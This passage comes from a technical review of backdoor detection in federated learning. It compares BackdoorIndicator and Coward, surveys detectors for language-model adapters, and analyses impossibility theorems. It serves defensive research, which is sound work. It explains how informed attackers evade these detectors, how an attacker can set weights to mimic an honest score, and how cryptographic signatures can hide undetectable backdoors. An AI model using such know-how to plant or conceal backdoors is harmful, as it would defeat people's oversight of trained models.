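| No penalty (λ = 0) | 89.0% | 20.7% | 65% |
| Stronger penalty (λ = 0.3) | 97.0% | 14.9% | 90% |
| 10 planting iterations | 95.0% | 16.0% | 84% |

Li and Dai's conclusion that the source of the images hardly affects detection holds for the true positive rate. But noise nearly doubles the false positive rate, and the estimates in the last column differ by a factor of almost two.

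A stronger penalty than the default lowered both error rates and raised main-task accuracy from 84.8% to 86.0%, whereas removing the penalty lowered accuracy to 76.1%. Training for 10 iterations instead of the default 200 also reduced false positives. Gentler planting probably helps because honest clients can more easily erase what was planted, but planting too gently should leave nothing for a backdoor to preserve. A theory should predict how gentle the planting should be.

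Simple counting can explain why 100 images are too few. Each of the ten labels then has about ten images, so a share of 95% requires all ten to keep their label. Suppose that each image does so independently with a probability of 0.75 after honest training. The chance that all ten survive for at least one label is

$$1 - (1 - 0.75^{10})^{10} \approx 0.44$$

With 800 images, a false alarm would require at least 76 of about 80 images to survive for some label, which would practically never happen by chance. But the false positive rate levels off at about 20%, so the remaining false alarms must come from something that affects many of a client's images together.

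Li and Dai note that a lower threshold catches more malicious updates but also rejects more honest ones. They chose a lower threshold for CIFAR-100 because the maintaining effect is weaker with more classes. No formula connects the number of classes to the right threshold, so a designer with a new dataset has to find the threshold by experiment.

### Honest clients that look malicious

Li and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to OOD bias, the tendency of neural networks to confidently assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class. Suppose an honest client has mostly pictures of trucks, and its trained model classifies every planted image as a truck. About 80 of the 800 images have "truck" as their planted label, and the model gets all of them right. The client scores 100%, although its model has retained nothing of the planted task.

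Li and colleagues checked this on models from a round in which the server had planted nothing. Some honest clients still had a class whose share was near or above the 95% threshold. Planting made the bias stronger and less stable, so the favoured class changed from round to round. They attribute this to the random labels, which can give two similar images different classes. Over all of training, BackdoorIndicator most often wrongly rejected the clients with the strongest bias.

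If many honest clients score 100%, even the highest possible threshold would reject them. The estimates in the table above are therefore probably optimistic, since they assume that raising the threshold can always reduce false positives to 5%.

Subtracting the bias might not help. A server could do this by checking whether images planted as "truck" are more likely to be classified as trucks than the other planted images are. The difference would be about zero for a biased honest client. But it would also be close to zero for the malicious client in Li and colleagues' example, whose model put nearly all OOD images in the attacker's target class. BackdoorIndicator's score may therefore partly reflect how far a backdoor spreads to unusual images in general, rather than how well it preserves the planted labels.

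### How Coward works

*Coward* looks for the opposite response. Its server plants the watermark, which consists of OOD images with fixed labels and triggered copies of some of them, all with label 8. A round is otherwise similar to BackdoorIndicator's:

1. The server trains the global model on both sets for five iterations, with a penalty on drift, and exchanges the BN statistics before sending it out.
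2. After the clients' training, it restores the statistics from the planting stage and measures the share of triggered copies that still get label 8.
3. It rejects clients whose share is below 5%.

Li and colleagues compared the two detectors at several levels of unevenness, with one attacker using ordinary training from round 1,000. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

| Main task | α | BackdoorIndicator TPR | BackdoorIndicator FPR | Coward TPR | Coward FPR |
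|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 97.5% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| | 0.6 | 94.0% | 26.1% | 99.0% | 9.2% |
| | 0.3 | 93.0% | 31.0% | 99.0% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 95.0% | 47.0% | 98.0% | 2.9% |
| | 0.6 | 81.0% | 47.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| | 0.3 | 76.0% | 43.6% | 98.0% | 8.6% |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 99.0% | 57.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| | 0.6 | 96.0% | 52.7% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| | 0.3 | 96.0% | 45.6% | 98.0% | 8.3% |

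*Coward* rejects far fewer honest clients, but its false positive rate rises with uneven data on all three tasks. BackdoorIndicator's rises only on CIFAR-10. On EMNIST it falls from 57.8% to 45.6% as the data become more uneven, whereas Li and Dai found that it rose from 21.3% at α = 0.9 to 36.7% at the more uneven α = 0.2. Both teams planted CIFAR-10 images in the EMNIST test. A theory of honest clients' scores would have to explain why the trend changes direction.

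*Coward* also did better than BackdoorIndicator against stealthier attacks that used a blended trigger and half the usual learning rate. It caught at least 94.5% of malicious updates on all three datasets and rejected less than 10% of honest ones. BackdoorIndicator caught at least 87% of malicious updates in all but one of these tests, but rejected 32% to 52% of honest ones. In the exception, a Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-10, it caught only 52.5%.

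Varying *Coward*'s threshold gives the best evidence of a wide gap between honest and malicious clients. A threshold of 1% caught 98% of malicious updates, and every higher threshold up to 20% caught all of them. The watermark had therefore almost vanished from the attackers' models, while most honest clients' models kept far more of it.

Li and colleagues argue that OOD bias does not harm *Coward*, because a high watermark score now counts in a client's favour. This is true only if the bias is towards the watermark's own label, 8. A bias towards any other class would lower the score and could get an honest client rejected. In their most extreme example, all the untriggered images were classified as label 8, so a collapse onto another class would be a harder test.

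The false positive rate evidently depends on the choice of label. Among the nine labels tested, it was lowest for label 8, the default ("ship" in CIFAR-10), at 4.0%, and highest for label 9 ("truck"), at 17.8%. The planted images were the same each time, so they alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps honest training changes the two classes differently, but this has to be measured.

The best planted images also depend on the main task. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, BackdoorIndicator had fewer false positives with photographs from CIFAR-100 (14.2%) than with handwritten characters (24.0%). For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it had more false positives with photographs (44.6%) than with handwritten characters (34.0%). A designer therefore can't simply choose images that resemble the main task.

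The amount of planting affects *Coward* differently from BackdoorIndicator. Coward's false positive rate was 11.6% with one iteration of planting, compared with 3.3% with five. It was 23.7% with 200 images, compared with 4.2% with 1,000. This makes sense because honest clients have to keep the watermark, so very light planting is a disadvantage.

### What if the attacker chooses the watermark's label?

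If the attacker's target label is also 8, the backdoor should maintain the watermark and the client should pass. Li and colleagues list this combination as coexistence in their summary of backdoor interactions, but their test of watermark labels left it out.

One result may be indirect evidence. When seven of the ten clients in a round were independent attackers with different triggers and targets, *Coward*'s true positive rate was 86%, compared with at least 98.5% for three or five such attackers. If one of the seven had target label 8 and always went undetected, the rate would be six in seven, or 86%. However, BackdoorIndicator's rate also fell, to 81%, in this test, so something that affects both detectors may be the cause. Separate results for each target label would show whether label 8 explains the drop.

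If the watermark label is fixed, an attacker whose target label happens to match it might pass in every round. If the server instead chose one of the ten labels at random each round, the two would match in only about a tenth of rounds, whatever the attacker's target. Li and colleagues suggest changing the watermark between rounds as future work, though not for this reason.

Planting two watermarks with different labels might close the gap completely, because no single target label can match both. The server would reject a client that erased either one. But honest clients would have to preserve both, so a 4% false positive rate on each could add up to as much as 8%. BackdoorIndicator avoids the problem by planting all the labels, but this requires taking the maximum over them, which is how OOD bias causes false alarms.

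Attackers who knew how BackdoorIndicator works lowered its true positive rate to 53%, and adding norm clipping raised the rate to 75%. Informed attackers lowered *Coward*'s true positive rate to 62.5% at worst, but backdoor accuracy in the global model reached only 23%.

### The quantities to predict

The designer's task is to catch as many malicious updates as possible at a fixed false positive rate. Let *d* stand for the design, meaning the planted images, labels and training settings, and let τ be the threshold. For a detector that rejects high scores *s*, the problem is

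$$\max_{d,\tau}\ \min_{a \in A}\ \Pr(s \ge \tau \mid \text{attack } a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(s \ge \tau \mid \text{honest}) \le \alpha_0$$

*A* is the set of attacks that the server should withstand, and $\alpha_0$ is the acceptable false positive rate. We take the minimum because we don't know in advance which attack the server will face. *Coward* rejects low scores, so its inequalities involving τ are reversed.

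If the scores follow bell curves, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5% is

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\Delta - 1.645\,\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\Big)$$

Here Δ is the gap between the average malicious and honest scores, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of honest and malicious scores. If the gap is 40 percentage points and both standard deviations are 15 points, the detector catches 85% of malicious updates. If honest clients become more varied and $\sigma_0$ rises to 20 points, it catches only 68%, although the gap is the same. A theory that explains only why backdoors preserve or destroy a planted task would therefore not be enough to set a threshold.

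The table lists what designers now find by trial and what a theory would have to supply instead.

| Quantity | Choices that now depend on trial | What the theory should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between honest and malicious scores | Planting iterations, penalty, number of images | How much of the planted task survives each kind of training, given the learning rate and number of local steps |
| Variance of honest scores across clients | The thresholds of 95%, 85% and 5% | The spread and extremes of honest scores, given how uneven the data are and how far training has progressed |
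| Best planted data and labels | Photographs, characters or noise; random or fixed labels; the choice of label 8 | Which images and labels give the largest gap relative to the spread |
| Triggers that leave no signal | Tests against a short list of known triggers | Which triggers barely change the score, and whether a second planted task would reveal them |

The kernel formula offers a starting point for all four. Its last term, the effect of the poisoned images, gives the gap. Its middle term, the effect of honest training, differs between clients and so gives part of the variance. The server could also use the formula to choose planted images that have high residual similarity to many possible triggers and little sensitivity to honest data, rather than sampling them at random.

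Residual similarity is hard to use in practice because it depends on the clients' private data. The server could use its own images as a rough substitute, or estimate the honest distribution from scores in earlier rounds. The second option works only if most clients in those rounds were honest and scores change slowly. Slow change is least likely early in training. A useful theory would let the designer work out how much error these approximations introduce.

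In the formula, a trigger leaves no signal if it has no residual similarity to the planted images. The signal is also small when the model is already close to assigning the target label to the triggered image, because the attacker's training then has little left to change. That might be why BackdoorIndicator had no effect on PFedBA, which optimises the trigger as well as the model. If so, planting different images would not help much, and the server would need another kind of defence. A simple way to check this explanation would be to measure the model's response to the PFedBA trigger before any poisoning.

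A useful theory would also predict how much harm a missed update does. The results for different learning rates showed that missing a tenth of malicious updates can leave backdoor accuracy at 13% or at 56%. A designer who cares about the final model might accept missing more small updates in order to miss fewer large ones.

### Language models and adapters

Li and Dai, Li and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues tested planted tasks only on image classifiers. Related detectors exist for language models, but none combines a planted task with federated training.

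The closest work is *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a language model with a backdoor learns a second one more easily than a clean model does. Its test measures the loss of a suspect model and a clean one on examples with a made-up trigger, and flags the suspect if its loss is lower by more than a threshold. *BackFlush* criticises other defences for requiring a clean reference model, but its own test requires one too. The test also compares losses at the start of training, so it measures how the suspect already responds to a new trigger rather than how quickly it learns. Li and colleagues similarly observed that a backdoor can spread to unusual images when the server has planted nothing.

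Other researchers work with adapters, small sets of trainable parameters added to a large model whose own parameters stay fixed. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated 20 statistics from each adapter's weights and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier separated poisoned from clean adapters with 100% accuracy on three families of language models. The method doesn't plant anything, but it needs examples of poisoned adapters to learn from.

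*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) describes reliable defences for federated training of adapters as largely an open problem. In one of its experiments, two of ten clients poisoned 5% of their data, and within 30 rounds the backdoor worked almost every time while ordinary accuracy stayed high. In the defence the paper proposes, each client sends the server a list of the adapter parameters that changed most. The server groups clients by how much their lists overlap and removes groups that look suspicious. It never sees the size of the changes, so it can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update. BackdoorIndicator and *Coward* can't work under secure aggregation, because their servers have to test each client's model separately.

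Moving planted tasks to language models would remove one complication. For image networks, both detectors depend on the server exchanging BN statistics. Language models usually have layer normalisation, which rescales each input by its own values and stores no running averages, so the server has no BN statistics to exchange. It is unknown whether maintenance and collision are visible without any correction in a network without BN layers.

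Other parts of the design have no obvious counterpart in language models. A language model has seen so many kinds of text that it is unclear what would count as OOD. A backdoor may also produce free text instead of one of ten labels, so two backdoors can have partly similar targets. An adapter has far fewer trainable parameters than the full model, so the planted task would probably overlap more with both the backdoor and honest training, and the gap between scores could grow or shrink.

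A text classifier with an adapter would be the simplest starting point, since its labels are fixed. The experimenter could plant one backdoor, then train on a second backdoor that has the same label in one run and a different label in another, and compare both runs with ordinary training.

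## What do impossibility results say about detecting backdoors?

BackdoorIndicator and *Coward* both missed some malicious updates. Better settings might fix that, but several theorems suggest that no detector can catch every backdoor. Their proofs concern a defender who receives a finished model, a dataset or a single input. A federated server can also plant its own task and watch how clients change it. Whether the limits apply to such a server depends on what each proof assumes.

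### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, whereas a backdoor attack changes the model itself. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues prove that if a network has adversarial examples, under certain conditions a small change to its weights gives it a backdoor.

The theorem concerns a fully connected network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, and with weight matrices that never lengthen a vector. Let $D$ be a set of ordinary examples and $D_{\text{edge}}$ the rare inputs that the attacker wants the network to misclassify. Suppose that altering each rare input by at most ε is enough to give it the attacker's label. Suppose also that the activations entering some layer are linearly independent across all the examples, and let ρ be the smallest singular value of the matrix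 that contains them. Then there is a change Δ to that layer's weights that gives the unaltered rare inputs the attacker's label and leaves every output for $D$ exactly as it was, with

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

To prove this, Wang and colleagues require the layer to produce the same output for each rare input as it used to produce for the altered version, and to keep its output for each ordinary example unchanged. The later layers then give the rare input the same result they gave the altered version. These requirements are linear equations in Δ. Independence guarantees that they have a solution, and the smallest solution satisfies the bound. The attacker in the two-photograph example who also trained on the clean car met similar requirements. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on Δ that grows as rare and ordinary inputs become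 more alike, which is one reason they recommend rare inputs to an attacker.

The theorem implies that a network robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, and Wang and colleagues call adversarial robustness a major open problem. However, the independence the theorem assumes requires the layer to take at least as many input numbers as there are examples. The fully connected layers of their CIFAR-10 network take 512 numbers each, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem also shows only that weights producing the backdoor exist, so a server can still be safe if it keeps the attacker from moving the global model to those weights.

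### Why checking a network is NP-hard

Wang and colleagues prove that detecting backdoors is NP-hard. The defender has a network *f* and a function *g* that gives the correct output for every input, and must decide whether the two differ on any input. Any such input counts as a backdoor. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula has *n* true-or-false variables and *m* clauses. Each clause contains three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

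1. The network has one input $x_k$ between 0 and 1 for each variable. It computes $\max(2x_k - 1, 0)$ to represent "true" and $\max(1 - 2x_k, 0)$ to represent "false".
2. For each clause, it adds the three matching values and caps the sum at 1.
3. It adds up the clause values, subtracts *m* − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero.

For the clause "$s_1$ or not $s_2$ or $s_3$", the inputs (1, 1, 0) give 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so the clause holds. An assignment that satisfies every clause gives the network an output of 1. Conversely, if the output is positive anywhere, rounding each input to 0 or 1 cannot lower the output, and the rounded inputs satisfy the formula. If *g* is zero everywhere, the network therefore has a "backdoor" exactly when the formula has a solution, and the solution is the trigger.

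NP-hardness means that a polynomial-time method for this check could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The result concerns the worst case, and the networks in the proof encode logic formulas rather than being trained on photographs. Real defenders also have no perfect *g*, and they would not call every ordinary mistake a backdoor.

Until October 2026, there was reason to think that the check takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* > 0. Since the network has one input per variable, the same would have applied to checking it. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, as given in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, is

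$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, but the running time is still far from polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis.

The check is still NP-hard, because that result never depended on the hypothesis, but its NP-hardness no longer suggests exponential running time. The refutation does not give defenders a faster check for networks in general, because translating an arbitrary network into a formula may require so many extra variables that the new algorithm is no faster. It also makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

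Wang and colleagues also argue that gradient-based searches miss backdoors in rare regions. They compare two functions of an image with *n* pixel values between 0 and 1. One is always zero, and the other is positive only if the mean brightness exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, both functions and their gradients are zero, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow. Their proof sets the threshold at 1/2, but half of all uniformly random images are brighter than that, so the region is not rare. A threshold of 3/4 repairs the proof, because the chance that a random image exceeds it is at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about $10^{-167}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. Still, testing an all-white image would reveal this backdoor, so the result shows a limit of gradient-based search, not of detection in general.

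### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask what a defender could achieve with unlimited computing power. A training set has *N* examples. With probability one half, an attacker has replaced a share γ of them, on average, with examples from a backdoor distribution $P_b$, and otherwise all of them come from the clean distribution $P_0$. The defender has to decide which, and guessing gives an error rate of 1/2. Pichler and colleagues compare four defenders:

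| What the defender has | Can the defender beat guessing for every backdoor distribution? |
|---|---|
| The trained model and some clean examples | No, if there are infinitely many possible examples |
| The training data and some clean examples | No, as above |
| The training data and exact knowledge of $P_0$ | No, as above |
| The training data and exact knowledge of $P_0$ and $P_b$ | Yes, if the two distributions are far enough apart |

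Each defender can do at least as well as the one in the row above, since anyone with the training data can train the model. Pichler and colleagues therefore had to prove the limit only for the third row. They require the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$ to be at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

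The proof takes a clean distribution in which all *K* possible examples are equally likely. The attacker draws *M* = β*K* of them at random to form a list, and takes its replacements from the list. The defender knows $P_0$ but not the list. If *M* is very large, the attacker will almost certainly never use the same entry twice, and without repeats the poisoned data look exactly like clean data. The calculation resembles the birthday problem, and it gives an error rate α of at least

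$$\alpha \ge \tfrac12 \exp\Big(\frac{-N^2}{M-N}\Big)$$

For images of CIFAR-10's size and β = 0.001, getting the error rate down to 10% would take at least $10^{3697}$ training images.

This number makes the bound look more alarming than it is. The attacker's list contains ordinary examples with their ordinary labels, so the "backdoor" in the proof has no trigger and no target label, and training on it would do little harm. If clean data never contain the attacker's images with the attacker's labels, β is 0 and the bound disappears. A defender who had the training data and knew $P_0$ exactly would then need to find only one such image. If an attacker poisons each of a client's 500 images with probability 5%, the chance that it poisons none of them is less than one in 100 billion. Detection is difficult in practice because a federated server has neither the data nor $P_0$.

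Pichler and colleagues give an example with wrong labels. Their detector tests the data along a single direction, and an attacker who knows the direction flips labels and shifts the points so that nothing changes along that direction. With about half of 150 examples poisoned, the test found nothing unusual (*p* = 0.24), although the poisoned data moved the classifier's decision boundary. Testing along a different direction would have exposed the attack.

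When there are few possible examples, counting how often each one occurs is enough to detect a backdoor. Under Pichler and colleagues' guarantee, about 27,000 training examples are enough for a 10% error rate if there are ten possible examples, γ is 10% and β is 0.001. With a hundred possible examples, the guarantee requires 3.8 million training examples.

They conclude that a detector must rely on assumptions about the attack or the data, but stress that detection can still work in specific cases. Their limit also doesn't cover methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, such as Fenaux and colleagues' fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a recent example of successful detection. Its detector examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, and it flagged every backdoor tested. But in one test it also flagged two of six clean models,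 both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, until the researchers rescaled each model's weight changes to a common size. A detector thus depends on assumptions about honest training as well as about attacks.

### Backdoors hidden with cryptography

Cryptography lets an attacker exploit the defender's limited computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce, to add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered classifier gives the attacker's answer when the input carries a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. A defender who can only submit inputs and observe outputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. With this construction, an attacker can build a network that is hard to check, whereas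 NP-hardness means only that some such networks exist.

A defender who can read the weights might notice the signature check. The paper therefore gives another construction for models built on random features, where a layer of random weights stays fixed and only the part above it is trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can then detect the backdoor, even with access to the architecture, weights and training data. In both constructions, the trainer holds a secret that the defender lacks.

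### A most powerful test for triggered inputs

*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves a positive result for an easier problem. The defender already has a backdoored model and must decide whether each new input carries the trigger. The defender also has *n* clean inputs, 1,000 by default, and a function that gives each input a suspicion score.

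One theorem guarantees a maximum false positive rate α for any suitable score, whatever the attack. The defender sets the threshold at the following quantile of the clean scores:

$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The false positive rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For *n* = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the square root is 4.3 percentage points, so a maximum false positive rate of 5% requires a threshold at the 99.3rd percentile. A maximum of 1% would require over 18,000 clean inputs.

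This guarantee does not tell the defender how many triggered inputs the test catches. To find the best possible test, Xian and colleagues assume that clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ, that the classifier is linear, and that the trigger adds a fixed vector γ of known length to the input. They prove that only one such trigger fits a given optimally backdoored classifier. This makes sense because a linear classifier has one direction that pushes inputs towards the target label most efficiently. The defender can work out the trigger from the model and so knows both distributions. The most powerful test then flags inputs *z* with a high value of

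$$\exp\big(z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - (z-\gamma)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\gamma)\big)$$

Even this test misses weak triggers. If Σ is the identity matrix and the false positive rate is 5%, it catches 26% of triggered inputs for a trigger of length 1, 64% for length 2 and 91% for length 3.

For real networks, Xian and colleagues replace the formula with a measure of how far an input's internal representation lies from those of clean inputs. Across ten attacks, a random triggered input scored higher than a random clean one 92% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 71% to 99% of the time on traffic signs. These results are consistent with the hypothesis-testing limit because the optimal test relies on strong assumptions about the trigger. Xian and colleagues say that without some assumption about the backdoor distribution, nobody can prove how much a detector catches.

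### Does a planted task escape these limits?

A server that plants a task has its own secret, the planted images and their labels, which it can change every round. It also chooses the model that clients start from. The table compares the server's position with the theorems' assumptions.

| Result | Main assumption | Does it limit a server with a planted task? |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors from adversarial examples | The attacker can set a layer's weights exactly | Not directly, because it concerns whether a backdoor exists |
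| NP-hardness | The defender must rule out every wrong output | No, the server only compares clients' scores |
| Rare regions | The defender searches for the trigger by gradients | No, the server does not look for the trigger |
| Hypothesis-testing limit | The detector must work for every backdoor distribution | Yes, but the hard case is nearly harmless |
| Signature check | The defender can't read the weights | No, the server has each client's weights |
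| Tampered random features | The attacker draws the random weights | No, the server initialises the model |

The hypothesis-testing limit applies to planting because the server can't learn more from planting a task than it could from the client's data. Suppose that honest clients all draw their data from $P_0$ and that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise train as instructed. A defender who had a client's data and knew $P_0$ could simulate the whole round, from planting the task to scoring the result. The server can't do better than this defender, and the theorem limits what this defender can detect. Keeping the detector secret doesn't help, because the attacker in the proof picks its list at random without knowing the detector. The limit also holds for attackers who can change their training, since this only gives them more options.

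Pichler and colleagues' analysis of a defender who knows both distributions leads to a more useful limit. Let *r* be the server's secret, and let $Q_0^r$ and $Q_1^r$ be the distributions of the models that honest and malicious clients return. If both kinds of client are equally likely, the server's error rate is at least

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{TV}(Q_0^r, Q_1^r)\big]$$

where TV is the total variation distance. Planting a task can help by pushing the two distributions apart. A detector that catches 95% of malicious updates and rejects 20% of honest ones proves a distance of at least 0.75 for that attack. A general guarantee would need a minimum distance for every update that carries a working backdoor.

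The linear model used earlier rules out such a minimum for a fixed planted task, because an attacker whose trigger had a private feature got the same indicator score as an honest client. Planting images with randomly chosen features would not solve this, because two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01. A guarantee would therefore have to assume that attackers' triggers share features with the planted images.

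It would also have to assume that the attacker doesn't know the planted images. In the same model, the indicator image was (1, 1, 1, 0) and the poisoned image was (1, 1, 0, 0). An attacker who knew both could choose the weights (0, 1, −1/3, 0), which give the poisoned image a score of 1, the benign image 0 and the indicator 0.67, the same score an honest model would give it. Wang and colleagues' construction extends this to a layer of a real network. The attacker adds the planted images to the ordinary examples and requires the same outputs for them as an honest client's model would give. This is possible as long as the activations are independent.

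Real attackers receive a model trained on the planted images, but not the images themselves. They could look for unusual images to which the model responds strangely, or compare it with the model from an earlier round. Attackers who knew how the detectors worked lowered the true positive rates of both BackdoorIndicator and *Coward*. No published theorem seems to cover the case where the server hides a task in a model, the attacker studies the model before sending an update, and the server tests that update. Such a theorem would have to bound how much the attacker can learn about the secret from the planted model.

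### Can a server guarantee few false alarms?

The closest existing guarantee for a secret planted task comes from *DyePack* (2025), a method for checking whether a language model has trained on a benchmark's test questions. The benchmark's owner plants several backdoors in the test set and picks each target at random from *K* options. These choices can't affect a model that never trained on the test set, so it matches each target with probability 1/*K*. With eight backdoors and ten options, it would match four or more targets 0.5% of the time.

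The proof does not apply to federated training. Every client starts from a model that the server has trained on the planted labels, so even an honest client's model depends on them. If an honest client did forget the labels completely, the guarantee would cover only the total number of matches. BackdoorIndicator uses the score for the best label, which the OOD bias described by Li and colleagues can still raise to 100%.

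Xian and colleagues' threshold rule looks easier to adapt to federated learning, although they leave that to future work. The server could use clients' scores from earlier rounds in place of clean inputs. But those scores are not independent samples from one distribution, because the global model changes and the same clients return. Some would also come from attackers. If a tenth of 1,000 past scores are malicious and higher than all the honest ones, the 99.3rd percentile lies among the malicious scores, and a detector with its threshold there catches only about 7% of similar attacks.

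A guarantee on the average false positive rate also doesn't ensure that false alarms are spread evenly across clients. With 100 clients, a rate of 5% could mean rejecting the same five honest clients every time. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with Krum, which accepts a single update per round. They divided pictures of Southwest Airlines planes between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from the attacker or from any of those ten clients.
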